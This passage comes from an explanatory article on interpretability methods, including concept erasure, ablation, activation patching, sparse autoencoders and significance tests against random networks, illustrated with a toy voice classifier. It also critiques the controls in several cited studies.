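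When the rest of the network is linear and a probe can read the property perfectly, LEACE only removes the difference in average score between recordings with and without the property. In the original toy network, breathy recordings average 0.96 and the others average −0.96. The breathy average is also why conditional filling gave breathiness credit. An investigator could calculate both averages from the outputs without looking at the activations.

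The two controls from amnesic probing would not reveal the error in a larger network. The first control removes one random direction. If the toy network had several hundred more units that never varied, this would hardly change its scores, while LEACE would still change them by 0.96. The second control gives the true value of breathiness back to the last layer. The layer could then add 1.92(B − 0.5) and recover the original scores exactly, which would count as evidence that the missing breathiness caused the change.

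Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a related result for null-space projection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They considered a classifier that predicts a person's profession without using gender, in data where the two are correlated. Even if some activations reveal gender perfectly, a standard probe for gender may also put weight on activations that encode profession. Projecting out the direction the probe uses then damages the profession classifier or makes it depend on gender. Kumar and colleagues list amnesic probing among the affected methods.

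SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, preserves the covariance between the activations and the main task's label. This does not solve the toy network's problem. Because the network has only two units, only one edit both erases the concept and preserves this covariance. That edit changes the scores by 0.375 when hum and breathiness are both present or both absent, and by 2.625 otherwise.

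A more promising remedy is to calculate the edit on recordings in which the signals are uncorrelated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers erasure within each class of the main task. In the toy dataset, hum and breathiness are independent among patients and among controls, so an edit calculated within either group changes only v and gives the correct answer. This approach would fail if, for example, one clinic had recorded its breathiest patients in its noisiest room. The investigator would then have to balance the recordings by hum as well, which requires knowing that hum is a possible shortcut.

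LEACE also leaves information that a nonlinear network could use. After the edit, u is 0.76 or −0.24 for breathy recordings and 1.24 or 0.24 for the others. The two groups have the same average, but a probe with a hidden layer could still identify every breathy recording from u.

### A task that requires the property

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) avoided much of this ambiguity by choosing a task that requires the property. BERT had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies". It does this well, so it must use some information about whether the subject is singular or plural. It was still unclear whether probes find the information that BERT uses.

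Lasri and colleagues used null-space projection to erase grammatical number from BERT's activations, separately at the noun and at the masked verb. The loss of readable information in later layers closely matched the loss of accuracy on the task. Erasing number at the noun reduced accuracy only up to the eighth layer, and erasing it at the verb did so only after the ninth. This is consistent with BERT passing the information from noun to verb in the earlier layers.

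They also swapped the edits, removing the directions that encode number in verbs at the noun and those for nouns at the verb, and neither swap reduced accuracy. This is a stricter control than removing random directions, because a probe can read number from the removed directions, though only for the other kind of word. General damage from null-space projection is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy, and the result shows that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs.

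Such a test is rarely possible with clinical classifiers. English grammar makes the choice between "goes" and "go" depend on the subject's number, but a classifier can separate patients from controls without any information about breathiness, as the toy network does.

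## How do interventions on activations test use?

Erasure starts from a named signal, such as breathiness, whereas ablation and activation patching start from a part of the network. An investigator picks one or more units, overwrites their activations while the network runs, and lets the later layers finish the computation. If the score changes, it depends on those activations, but the change doesn't show what information they carry.

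### Ablation

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that contains no information about the recording. The investigator runs the network on a set of recordings with and without the replacement and compares the scores or accuracy. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average over the dataset, or its activation in another randomly chosen recording (resampling).

In the toy network, setting u to zero gives every recording a score of −2, so the network classifies all 100 speakers as controls and its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Setting v to zero changes nothing. Replacing u with its average of 0.5 gives every recording a score of 0, which also counts as "control", and resampling u gives 50% accuracy on average. All three replacements correctly show that the network uses u but not v.

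In other networks the choice of replacement value matters. Suppose the network computed 4u − 3w + 1, where w is 1 for every recording. The scores would be the same as before. Setting w to zero would raise every score by 3, so the network would classify every recording as a patient's and be right half the time. An investigator might conclude that w carries a signal as important as hum, although it carries no information about the recording. Replacing w with its average, or with its value in another recording, would leave the scores unchanged.

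Replacing a unit with its average can mislead too, because the unit may never take that value. No recording gives u a value of 0.5. If a later layer computed 4|u − 0.5|, the result would be 2 with or without hum, but replacing u with its average would lower it to 0. Resampling avoids this by using only values that the unit takes. It amounts to permutation importance applied to a hidden unit, and in the toy network it gives u the same 40 points that shuffling gave hum. But like shuffling inputs, it can create combinations that never occur, in this case of activations.

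Ablation needs a random control, just as amnesic probing does. Suppose a probe links 20 of an encoder's 768 activations to hum in recordings, and ablating them lowers a classifier's accuracy by 12 points. The investigator should also ablate many random sets of 20 activations from the same layer. If 99 random sets all do less damage, the chance of such a result from a set with nothing special about it is only 1 in 100. The random activations should vary across recordings about as much as the chosen ones, because replacing an activation that hardly varies has little effect, whatever information it carries.

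Such a control shows that the chosen activations matter more than others, but possibly for a reason other than hum. A further check is to see which recordings the ablation affects. In the toy network, zeroing u changes the scores of the 50 recordings with hum and no others.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second recording that the investigator has chosen for comparison. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three runs:

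1. Run the network on the "clean" input, which produces the output of interest, and store the activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" input, which does not.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component with its stored activation from the clean run.

The names "clean" and "corrupted" are awkward for a hum detector, because the clean recording is the one with the hum. In the toy network, suppose the clean recording has hum and breathiness and the corrupted one has neither, so their scores are 2 and −2. Copying u from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the score to 2, which restores the whole difference, while copying v leaves it at −2.

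The result of a patch depends on which two recordings are used. If both had hum and only one was breathy, copying u would change nothing, because u would be the same in both. Testing hum therefore requires recordings that differ in hum and as little else as possible, such as one recording with and without added room noise. Recordings of different speakers in different rooms differ in almost everything, and a patch would transfer every difference that passes through the chosen component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that patching and ablation test a component's role only on a specified distribution of inputs.

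The measured effect of an intervention also depends on which output is compared. The predicted class can stay the same when the score changes a lot, and probabilities near 0 and 1 change little even when the score changes substantially. If the network converts its score s to a probability by 1 / (1 + e^−s), raising the score from −2 to 2 raises the probability by 0.76, but raising it by another 4 adds only 0.12. The raw score is usually safer for comparing the sizes of effects.

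In Kalnare's 2025 thesis, *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks*, copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient for the output, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when several components do the same job.

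### Two copies of the hum unit

Suppose the toy network has two units, u₁ and u₂, which both equal 1 when there is hum, and computes

score = 4 min(1, u₁ + u₂) − 2

Every recording gets the same score as in the original network. Zeroing either u₁ or u₂ alone changes nothing, because the other still brings the minimum to 1. Zeroing both gives every recording a score of −2 and lowers the accuracy to 50%. Someone who tested the units one at a time would find none that mattered, even though the network uses only hum.

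The opposite network needs both copies. Its score is 4 max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1) − 2, and it also gives real recordings the usual scores. The table shows how the two networks respond to interventions.

| Intervention | Either copy is enough | Both copies are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording with hum, one copy set to 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Recording with hum, both set to 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Recording without hum, one copy set to 1 | 2 | −2 |
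| Recording without hum, both set to 1 | 2 | 2 |

If either copy is enough for a "patient" score, each is sufficient but not necessary, so zeroing single units misses them. If the network needs both copies, each is necessary but not sufficient. Patching in both directions therefore finds the copies in either network.

Resampling would also have found them. If an investigator resamples u₁ in the first network, half of the recordings without hum receive a value of 1 and a score of 2, and accuracy falls to 70%. Zero failed as a replacement because it means "no hum", which the other copy can override.

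These remedies would fail if the output depended on the majority of three units, as it did with the three microphones. An investigator would have to change at least two units together, and a layer with 768 activations has 294,528 pairs and about 75 million sets of three. Finding no effect from changing one unit is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the information in that unit, especially since later layers of a language model can partly make up for a missing component.

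### Patching a network that recognises speakers

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) patched a small transformer network that identifies which of nine men is pronouncing Japanese vowels. Each of its three layers has eight attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence. The network receives 25 time steps of 12 acoustic measurements, and it identified the speaker correctly in 97.6% of 370 test recordings.

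Kalnāre and colleagues picked one of the network's few errors, a recording for which it gave the right speaker a probability of only 0.107. They copied in activations from another recording of the same man, which the network had classified with near certainty. They repeated the experiment with a pair of recordings from a different speaker, where the starting probability was 0.185. The table shows how much some of the patches raised the probability of the right speaker.

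| Patched component | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, all heads | +0.89 | +0.67 |
| Second layer, all heads | +0.87 | +0.41 |
| Third layer, all heads | +0.82 | +0.55 |
| First layer, head 0 | +0.44 | −0.08 |
| First layer, head 3 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| First layer, head 5 | +0.40 | −0.09 |
| First layer, head 6 | +0.68 | +0.15 |

In the first pair, the effects of patching the first layer's eight heads individually added up to 3.40, but patching all eight together raised the probability by only 0.89. The heads' contributions overlap, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Within head 6, by contrast, the effects of patching single time steps added up to 0.43, less than the 0.68 from patching the whole head. Patches could also interfere with each other. After five single-step patches had raised the probability to 0.54, adding a sixth lowered it to 0.48, although the sixth raised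 the probability when applied alone.

Kalnāre and colleagues conclude that a handful of heads drive most of the computation, but their evidence is thin. They write that five heads in the first layer each raise the probability above 0.78, but their heatmap shows this only for head 6. For the other four, the probability is between 0.51 and 0.69. Heads 0 and 5, two of the five, slightly lowered the probability in the second pair. The first layer had the largest effect in both pairs, but the ranking of its heads differed between them.

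The experiment also doesn't show what information the heads carry. Two recordings of the same man can differ in timing and pronunciation, and the patches copied those differences along with anything distinctive about his voice. Patching from a third speaker would have been a useful control, because if the heads carry speaker identity, the network's output should have shifted towards that speaker instead.

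### Patching speech recognisers

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues applied ablation and patching to Whisper in *Beyond Transcription* (AAAI). Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, so they collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that tended to trigger this. They then zeroed parts of the decoder, the half of the network that writes the transcript, or replaced those parts' activations with ones from a recording that didn't cause repetition.

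Changing the decoder's self-attention, which uses the text generated so far, or its feed-forward layers had no measurable effect. Changing the cross-attention, which uses the encoder's representation of the audio, often stopped the repetition. Patching it in layer 23 resolved 76% of cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13%. One of the 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, suppressed repetition by 78.1% on its own.

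Intervening on some parts of the decoder had no effect, which is a partial control because it shows that disturbing the decoder does not generally stop the repetition. But the figures do not show that the loops start in these heads. Intervening on either layer 23 or the head in layer 18 stopped most of the repetitions. Many loops therefore probably depended on both, and interrupting a loop at either point may be enough to end it.

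In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues generated 700 spoken sentences containing words that are unlikely in context, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper transcribed the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them. Patching in activations from white noise restored the spoken word in 136 of these cases. Patches to the encoder worked in 130 cases and patches to the decoder in 126. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the bias towards the expected word originates in the encoder, which many researchers had assumed to handle only the sound.

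That inference needs a control that the paper's main text does not report. The overlapping counts suggest that a case counted as restored if any one patch worked, and Whisper has 160 attention and feed-forward blocks to try, even without patching single heads. When Whisper gives two similar words nearly equal probability, some of those patches might switch the output to the other word by chance. Applying the same patches to unlikely words that Whisper had transcribed correctly would show how often noise changes a correct word to an incorrect one. Glazer and colleagues also found that probes on the encoder's last layer could tell categories such as fruits and clothing apart with 85.6% accuracy on average. This is evidence that the encoder represents meaning, but it does not show that this information affects the transcript.

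### Sparse autoencoders

Ablating single units works best if each unit represents one property, but units in large networks usually respond to several unrelated properties, perhaps because the network has more properties to represent than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these properties by rewriting each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to 1990s research on sparse coding.

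Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common form. For a vector of activations x, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, and each number in z says how active that entry is. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises differences between the original activations and the reconstruction x̂. The second penalises activity in the code, so most entries are zero for any given input, and a larger λ makes the code sparser. A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the K most active entries. The dictionary can have far more entries than x, such as a million for a few thousand activations.

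Researchers name an entry by showing a language model texts in which the entry is very active and texts in which it isn't, and asking what the first group has in common. They check the name by asking a language model to mark the texts in a set that fit it, then measuring how well the marks agree with the entry's activity. For speech, a person can listen to the recordings that activate an entry most.

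These names describe correlations, and they can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found an entry in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly but had been automatically named "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another entry detected the phrase "living room" in English but did not respond to its French translation, so it tracked the English phrase rather than the concept.

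Even a correct name leaves open whether the network uses the entry. Suppose someone trains an autoencoder with three entries on the toy network's u and v, and fixes the length of each entry at 1 so that the penalty is meaningful. A recording with both hum and breathiness has activations (1, 1). Separate entries for u and v would need a total activity of 2 to reproduce this, but a single diagonal entry, (0.71, 0.71), needs only 1.41. Since 37 of the 100 recordings have both signals, a moderate penalty favours this dictionary:

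| Entry | Active for | Score after removing the entry |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 13 recordings with hum only | Falls from 2 to −2 |
| (0, 1) | 13 recordings with breathiness only | Stays at −2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 37 recordings with both | Falls from 2 to −2 |

The name "breathiness without hum" fits the second entry, but removing that entry never changes the score. The diagonal entry is active for 36 patients and one control, so a clinician who listened to the recordings might name it "Parkinson's voice". Removing it changes the score of all 37 recordings, but the whole effect comes from u, so the change doesn't confirm that the network detects the illness. Intervening on an entry can show that its direction affects the score, but the investigator must still vary hum and breathiness separately to learn why.

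Kalnāre and colleagues trained an autoencoder on their speaker recogniser and found an entry in its code whose strongest responses all came from recordings of one man. Each recording had peaks in three of the 12 measurements and a dip in a fourth at about the same moment. They suggest that the entry detects this pattern. Kalnāre's thesis describes testing such a suggestion by raising the entry's activity, converting the code back into activations, inserting them into the classifier and checking whether the prediction changes. According to the thesis, nobody did this for the speaker recogniser.

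### Dictionary entries against simple probes

Kantamneni and colleagues judged sparse autoencoders by whether they helped with a practical task, because there is no known list of what a language model represents. They collected 113 yes/no properties of text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each property, they chose up to 128 dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used Gemma's activations directly, including logistic regression.

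For each property, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with the autoencoder probes added. They selected autoencoder probes for 14 of the 113 properties, but adding these probes slightly lowered average performance on test data. The probes also gave no meaningful advantage when there was little training data or the classes were very unequal in size. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than the autoencoder probes on average when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

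An earlier report had favoured autoencoder probes that used each entry's maximum over a whole text instead of its value at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. An investigator testing whether breathiness can be read from a layer has little reason to train an autoencoder first.

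Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a property that someone has already named. A probe trained directly on the activations does well on such tests because the autoencoder's reconstruction contains no information that the activations lack. They argue that autoencoders are valuable instead for finding properties that nobody has named. In one study they cite, researchers trained an autoencoder on embeddings of news headlines, selected the entries that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder.

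Kantamneni and colleagues made a discovery of this kind themselves. One dictionary entry distinguished human from AI-written text fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice a clear shortcut in the dataset, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They then showed that an ordinary probe, a logistic regression classifier, could also have led them to the shortcut. When they ran it over 2.8 million words and word fragments of other text, it too was most active on punctuation. They concede that a single probe reveals only its most relevant pattern, while a dictionary can separate several.

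The reply is fairly persuasive for clinical speech, since nobody can list every way in which two clinics' recordings might differ. Researchers have already trained a sparse autoencoder on a Parkinson's speech classifier. Peng and colleagues point out that once an entry has a name, researchers can label the data for the named property directly and discard the entry, so an unreliable entry does little lasting harm. Researchers can use those labels to check whether the property predicts the diagnosis, but they still need to intervene on the recordings or the activations to find out whether the classifier uses it.

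### How much inputs and components have in common

Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to inputs and attribution to a network's components share the same techniques and differ mainly in what they perturb. Hiding part of an image corresponds to patching a component, and researchers have calculated Shapley values for both inputs and units. LIME also has a counterpart, which ablates random sets of components and fits a linear model to the results. (Zhang and colleagues include a third kind of attribution, to training examples, which usually involves retraining.)

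The argument is exactly right within one layer. Let h(x) be the layer's activations for a recording x, and let g be the rest of the network, so the score is g(h(x)). An attribution method needs only a function and a list of numbers to put into it. It explains the score by inputs when applied to the whole network and x, and by activations when applied to g and h(x).

The same weaknesses therefore appear inside the network. Researchers often approximate patching with gradients because this takes three passes through the network in total, whereas patching needs a new run for each component. The approximation multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the score. It is exact for the original toy network, which is linear. With the two copies of the hum unit in 4 min(1, u₁ + u₂) − 2, the methods divide the credit for a recording with hum as follows,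 using zero as the baseline:

| Method | Credit for each copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing one copy at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the recording × activation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 4 |

Zeroing both copies lowers the score by 4, so only the last two methods account for the whole effect. The table would be the same if u₁ and u₂ were two hum columns in the input. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues should also apply to activations, since it concerns functions of continuous numbers and doesn't assume where the numbers come from.

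SHAP with independent filling intervenes on the input, much as patching intervenes on a hidden layer. This undermines the contrast in Kalnare's thesis between SHAP as correlational and patching as causal.

The match is worse across layers. A program can set each of a network's inputs separately, but changing an early component also changes the later ones that depend on it. If u passes its value to a second unit w, and the score is 4w − 2, zeroing either unit lowers the score of a recording with hum by 4. Adding the two effects would count the same signal twice. This is probably part of why each layer of the speaker recogniser seemed able to correct the first error almost on its own.

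A bigger difference is that named inputs already have a meaning, while activations do not. Probes and sparse autoencoders address this problem, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders fall outside their scheme. An autoencoder only produces new parts, and a separate attribution method could then divide credit for a prediction among them. The diagonal entry in the toy dictionary shows that these parts need not correspond to separate signals.

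## How do the methods fare when the true signal is known?

Anyone can check an explanation of the toy network, because its five lines show what it uses. Researchers can run a similar check on a real network by planting a signal in the training data, confirming that the network responds to it, and testing whether an explanation reveals the signal.

### Planted artefacts in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted known artefacts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand task, which was to estimate the patient's age group, the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty. They trained other networks on images with a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. To confirm that a network had learned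 an artefact, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the artefact's class. More than 85% moved in the networks they treated as relying on the artefact, compared with fewer than 10% in ordinary networks, whichever artefact they added to the latter's images.

The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods produced saliency maps. A concept method called TCAV measured how sensitive a class score was to a direction in the activations that represents a concept, such as "hospital tag". The investigator defines the concept with examples. The third kind estimated which training images had most influenced a prediction.

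If a network relies on the tag, the ideal saliency map of a tagged image highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the real maps with this ideal using a similarity index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score less than 0.005. Each cell of the table shows the similarity first for a network that relies on the tag, then for an ordinary network given the same tagged images.

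| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but also when it doesn't. For the dog images, the maps from these two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. Some of the highlighting in the second case may be partly accurate, because the tag could slightly shift an ordinary network's score without changing the predicted class. Even so, a clinician who sees the tag highlighted can't tell whether the diagnosis depended on it.

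The blurred background was harder to detect. None of the attribution methods revealed it reliably. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with no false positives, but it missed the blur. Room hum is more like the blur than the tag because it runs through the whole recording.

All of this assumes that the investigator knows which artefact to look for. Someone who doesn't may only examine images without it, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their figures are less clear, because the networks' maps of the hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But a hospital with one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and the maps from any two separately trained networks might differ as much.

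They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who had no warning about artefacts gave a classifier that relied on one a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without. The explanations made people slightly warier, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among those who knew what to look for, only the TCAV users gave it a median rating below the midpoint of 3, at 2.

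### A benchmark for methods that work inside the network

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a mechanistic interpretability benchmark with two tracks, compared patching, sparse autoencoders and related methods on four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

In the first track, a method must find a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. To test a circuit C, the researchers patch everything outside it with activations from a contrasting input and calculate

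f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in score between the right answer and the right answer for the contrasting input, N is the intact network, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A circuit that fully reproduces the intact network's score difference has an f of 1. Because larger circuits can reproduce it more easily, Mueller and colleagues average the distance between f and 1 over circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so a perfect method would score 0.

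The best method overall scored between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. This method approximates patching with gradients and, like Integrated Gradients, adds them up over several steps between the two inputs.

A low score shows that a circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but not that the network normally works that way. For a stricter test, the researchers trained a network to implement a circuit they had chosen in advance. They then measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Gradient approximations for single connections scored between 0.71 and 0.81, while patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues point out that they had to use fewer examples for exact patching, and that it tests connections one at a time, which misses joint effects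 such as those of the two hum units. A score so far below guessing is still surprising, and is a reason not to treat exact patching as the standard for other methods.

The second track starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate step in the computation. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might carry a one from the units column. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If certain activations hold the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

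| What the method copies | Position of the right answer (multiple choice) | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to make the swaps succeed | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected units | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder entries | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

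Mueller and colleagues conclude that dictionary entries are no better than plain units for locating a known variable, and in this table the entries are worse. This agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' results on probes. Peng and colleagues' reply also applies here, because every test in this track begins with a variable someone has already named. The trained directions have an advantage because they are trained to optimise the same score the benchmark reports.

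The true signal is less certain in this track than in the planted-artefact tests. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether the scores for addition are low because the methods failed to find the carry or because the model adds numbers in some other way.

### Explanations of random networks

Researchers can also test a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches, which have all produced plausible explanations of random networks.

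The paper proposes a significance test. The investigator applies a method to the trained network and records a measure of success T, such as a probe's accuracy. They then repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048.

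With 100 random networks, the test changed the results of some familiar probing experiments. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in the random networks. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than their random counterparts. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another language model. Its word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

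If a trained network beats random networks, that is evidence that training made a signal easier to read, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses it. A classifier that doesn't beat them may still use the signal, because a random layer could pass breathiness through almost intact to a final layer that relies on it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls full randomisation a low bar and suggests further comparisons, each of which answers a different question. Researchers can randomise only one block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy of the network. The paper also recommends that they report how much their explanation varies with the random seed, the dataset and their analysis choices, and name the alternatives they have not ruled out.

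### Many mechanisms for one small network

Those alternatives can be numerous even when a network is small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

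They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR. For each, they searched for groups of units where swapping activations between inputs had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms, so a perfect match does not establish which algorithm the network uses.

The number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zero or one, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

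These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and many of the circuits presumably overlap. Deleting the rest of the network is also a weak test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network much like the one with two hum units, in which units A and B both copy the input and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce its outputs. But if the input is 0 and an investigator sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the circuit {B} fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}.

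In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A and B are equally small. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it serves a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. For example, a clinic may want to know whether hum changes its classifier's score. Adding hum to a given recording has one effect on the score, even if several circuits could account for it.

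### A head that attends to annotations

Hospital software often stamps text in the corner of an X-ray, and a classifier could learn to use that text as a shortcut. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched for such a shortcut in a network that divides images into patches and was trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays. One of its 144 attention heads, L8H10, stood out because it could put 35% of its attention on a single patch. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, L8H10 attended more than twice as strongly to the top-left corner as to the centre.

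To check whether the text drew the head's attention, they filled the corner with texture matching its surroundings. The head's attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Its attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in the images where the head had favoured the corner, and hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to something in the corner, most likely the text.

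They then ablated L8H10 in a classifier that other developers had trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 10 of the 200 images: 4.9% of those where the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% of the rest (p = 0.34). In a second classifier, only one diagnosis changed. Ablating two more heads along with L8H10 in the first classifier changed 10% of the diagnoses, again with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.532).

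Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute these null results to redundancy and conclude that the classifier has a shortcut that tests of its output cannot detect, but their experiments don't show this. Filling in the corners changed where a head directed its attention, in a network that had never learned to diagnose anything. Diagnoses for the filled-in images would have been the decisive test, but Muhumuza and Kalenzi report none. If several redundant heads carried the shortcut, removing the text would still affect them all at once and change the diagnoses.

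The ablations have other weaknesses. The two extra heads were chosen for their concentrated attention rather than for an observed preference for text. Without ablations of random heads for comparison, it is unclear whether 10 changed diagnoses is a large number. Muhumuza and Kalenzi retrained all the layers of the original network on 200 chest X-rays, and L8H10 still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images. They take this to mean that training rewards the shortcut, but it could also mean that so little training barely affected the head. On the current evidence, the classifiers may not use the annotations.

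### Aircraft parts and dictionary entries

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared changes to the image with changes to the activations in one classifier, which recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last stage describes an image as a 7 × 7 grid of activation vectors, and Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries on these vectors. He selected eight entries that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each entry, he took the 50 grid cells where it was most active and either suppressed the entry or blurred the matching part of the image.

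| Intervention | Average drop in the right class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the entry in all cells | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random entry in all cells | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur the matching cell | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random cell | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the matching 3 × 3 cells | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur random 3 × 3 cells | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Sharma interprets this to mean that the entries point to important regions of the image, while the classifier spreads its evidence over many entries. This is plausible, but the two interventions differ greatly in size. Blurring nine cells removes almost all the information the classifier could get from that part of the aircraft, whereas suppressing an entry removes one direction from the activations. Suppressing groups of related entries, as Sharma suggests for future work, would make the comparison fairer.

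Both random controls are also easy to beat. In a sparse code, a randomly chosen entry is usually inactive, so suppressing it does nothing. A random region may contain mostly sky or runway. The blurring results therefore show that the region around the landing gear matters more than an average region, but not that the classifier uses the landing gear itself. With only eight hand-picked entries, it is hard to say how typical the results are.

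### Chest drains instead of collapsed lungs

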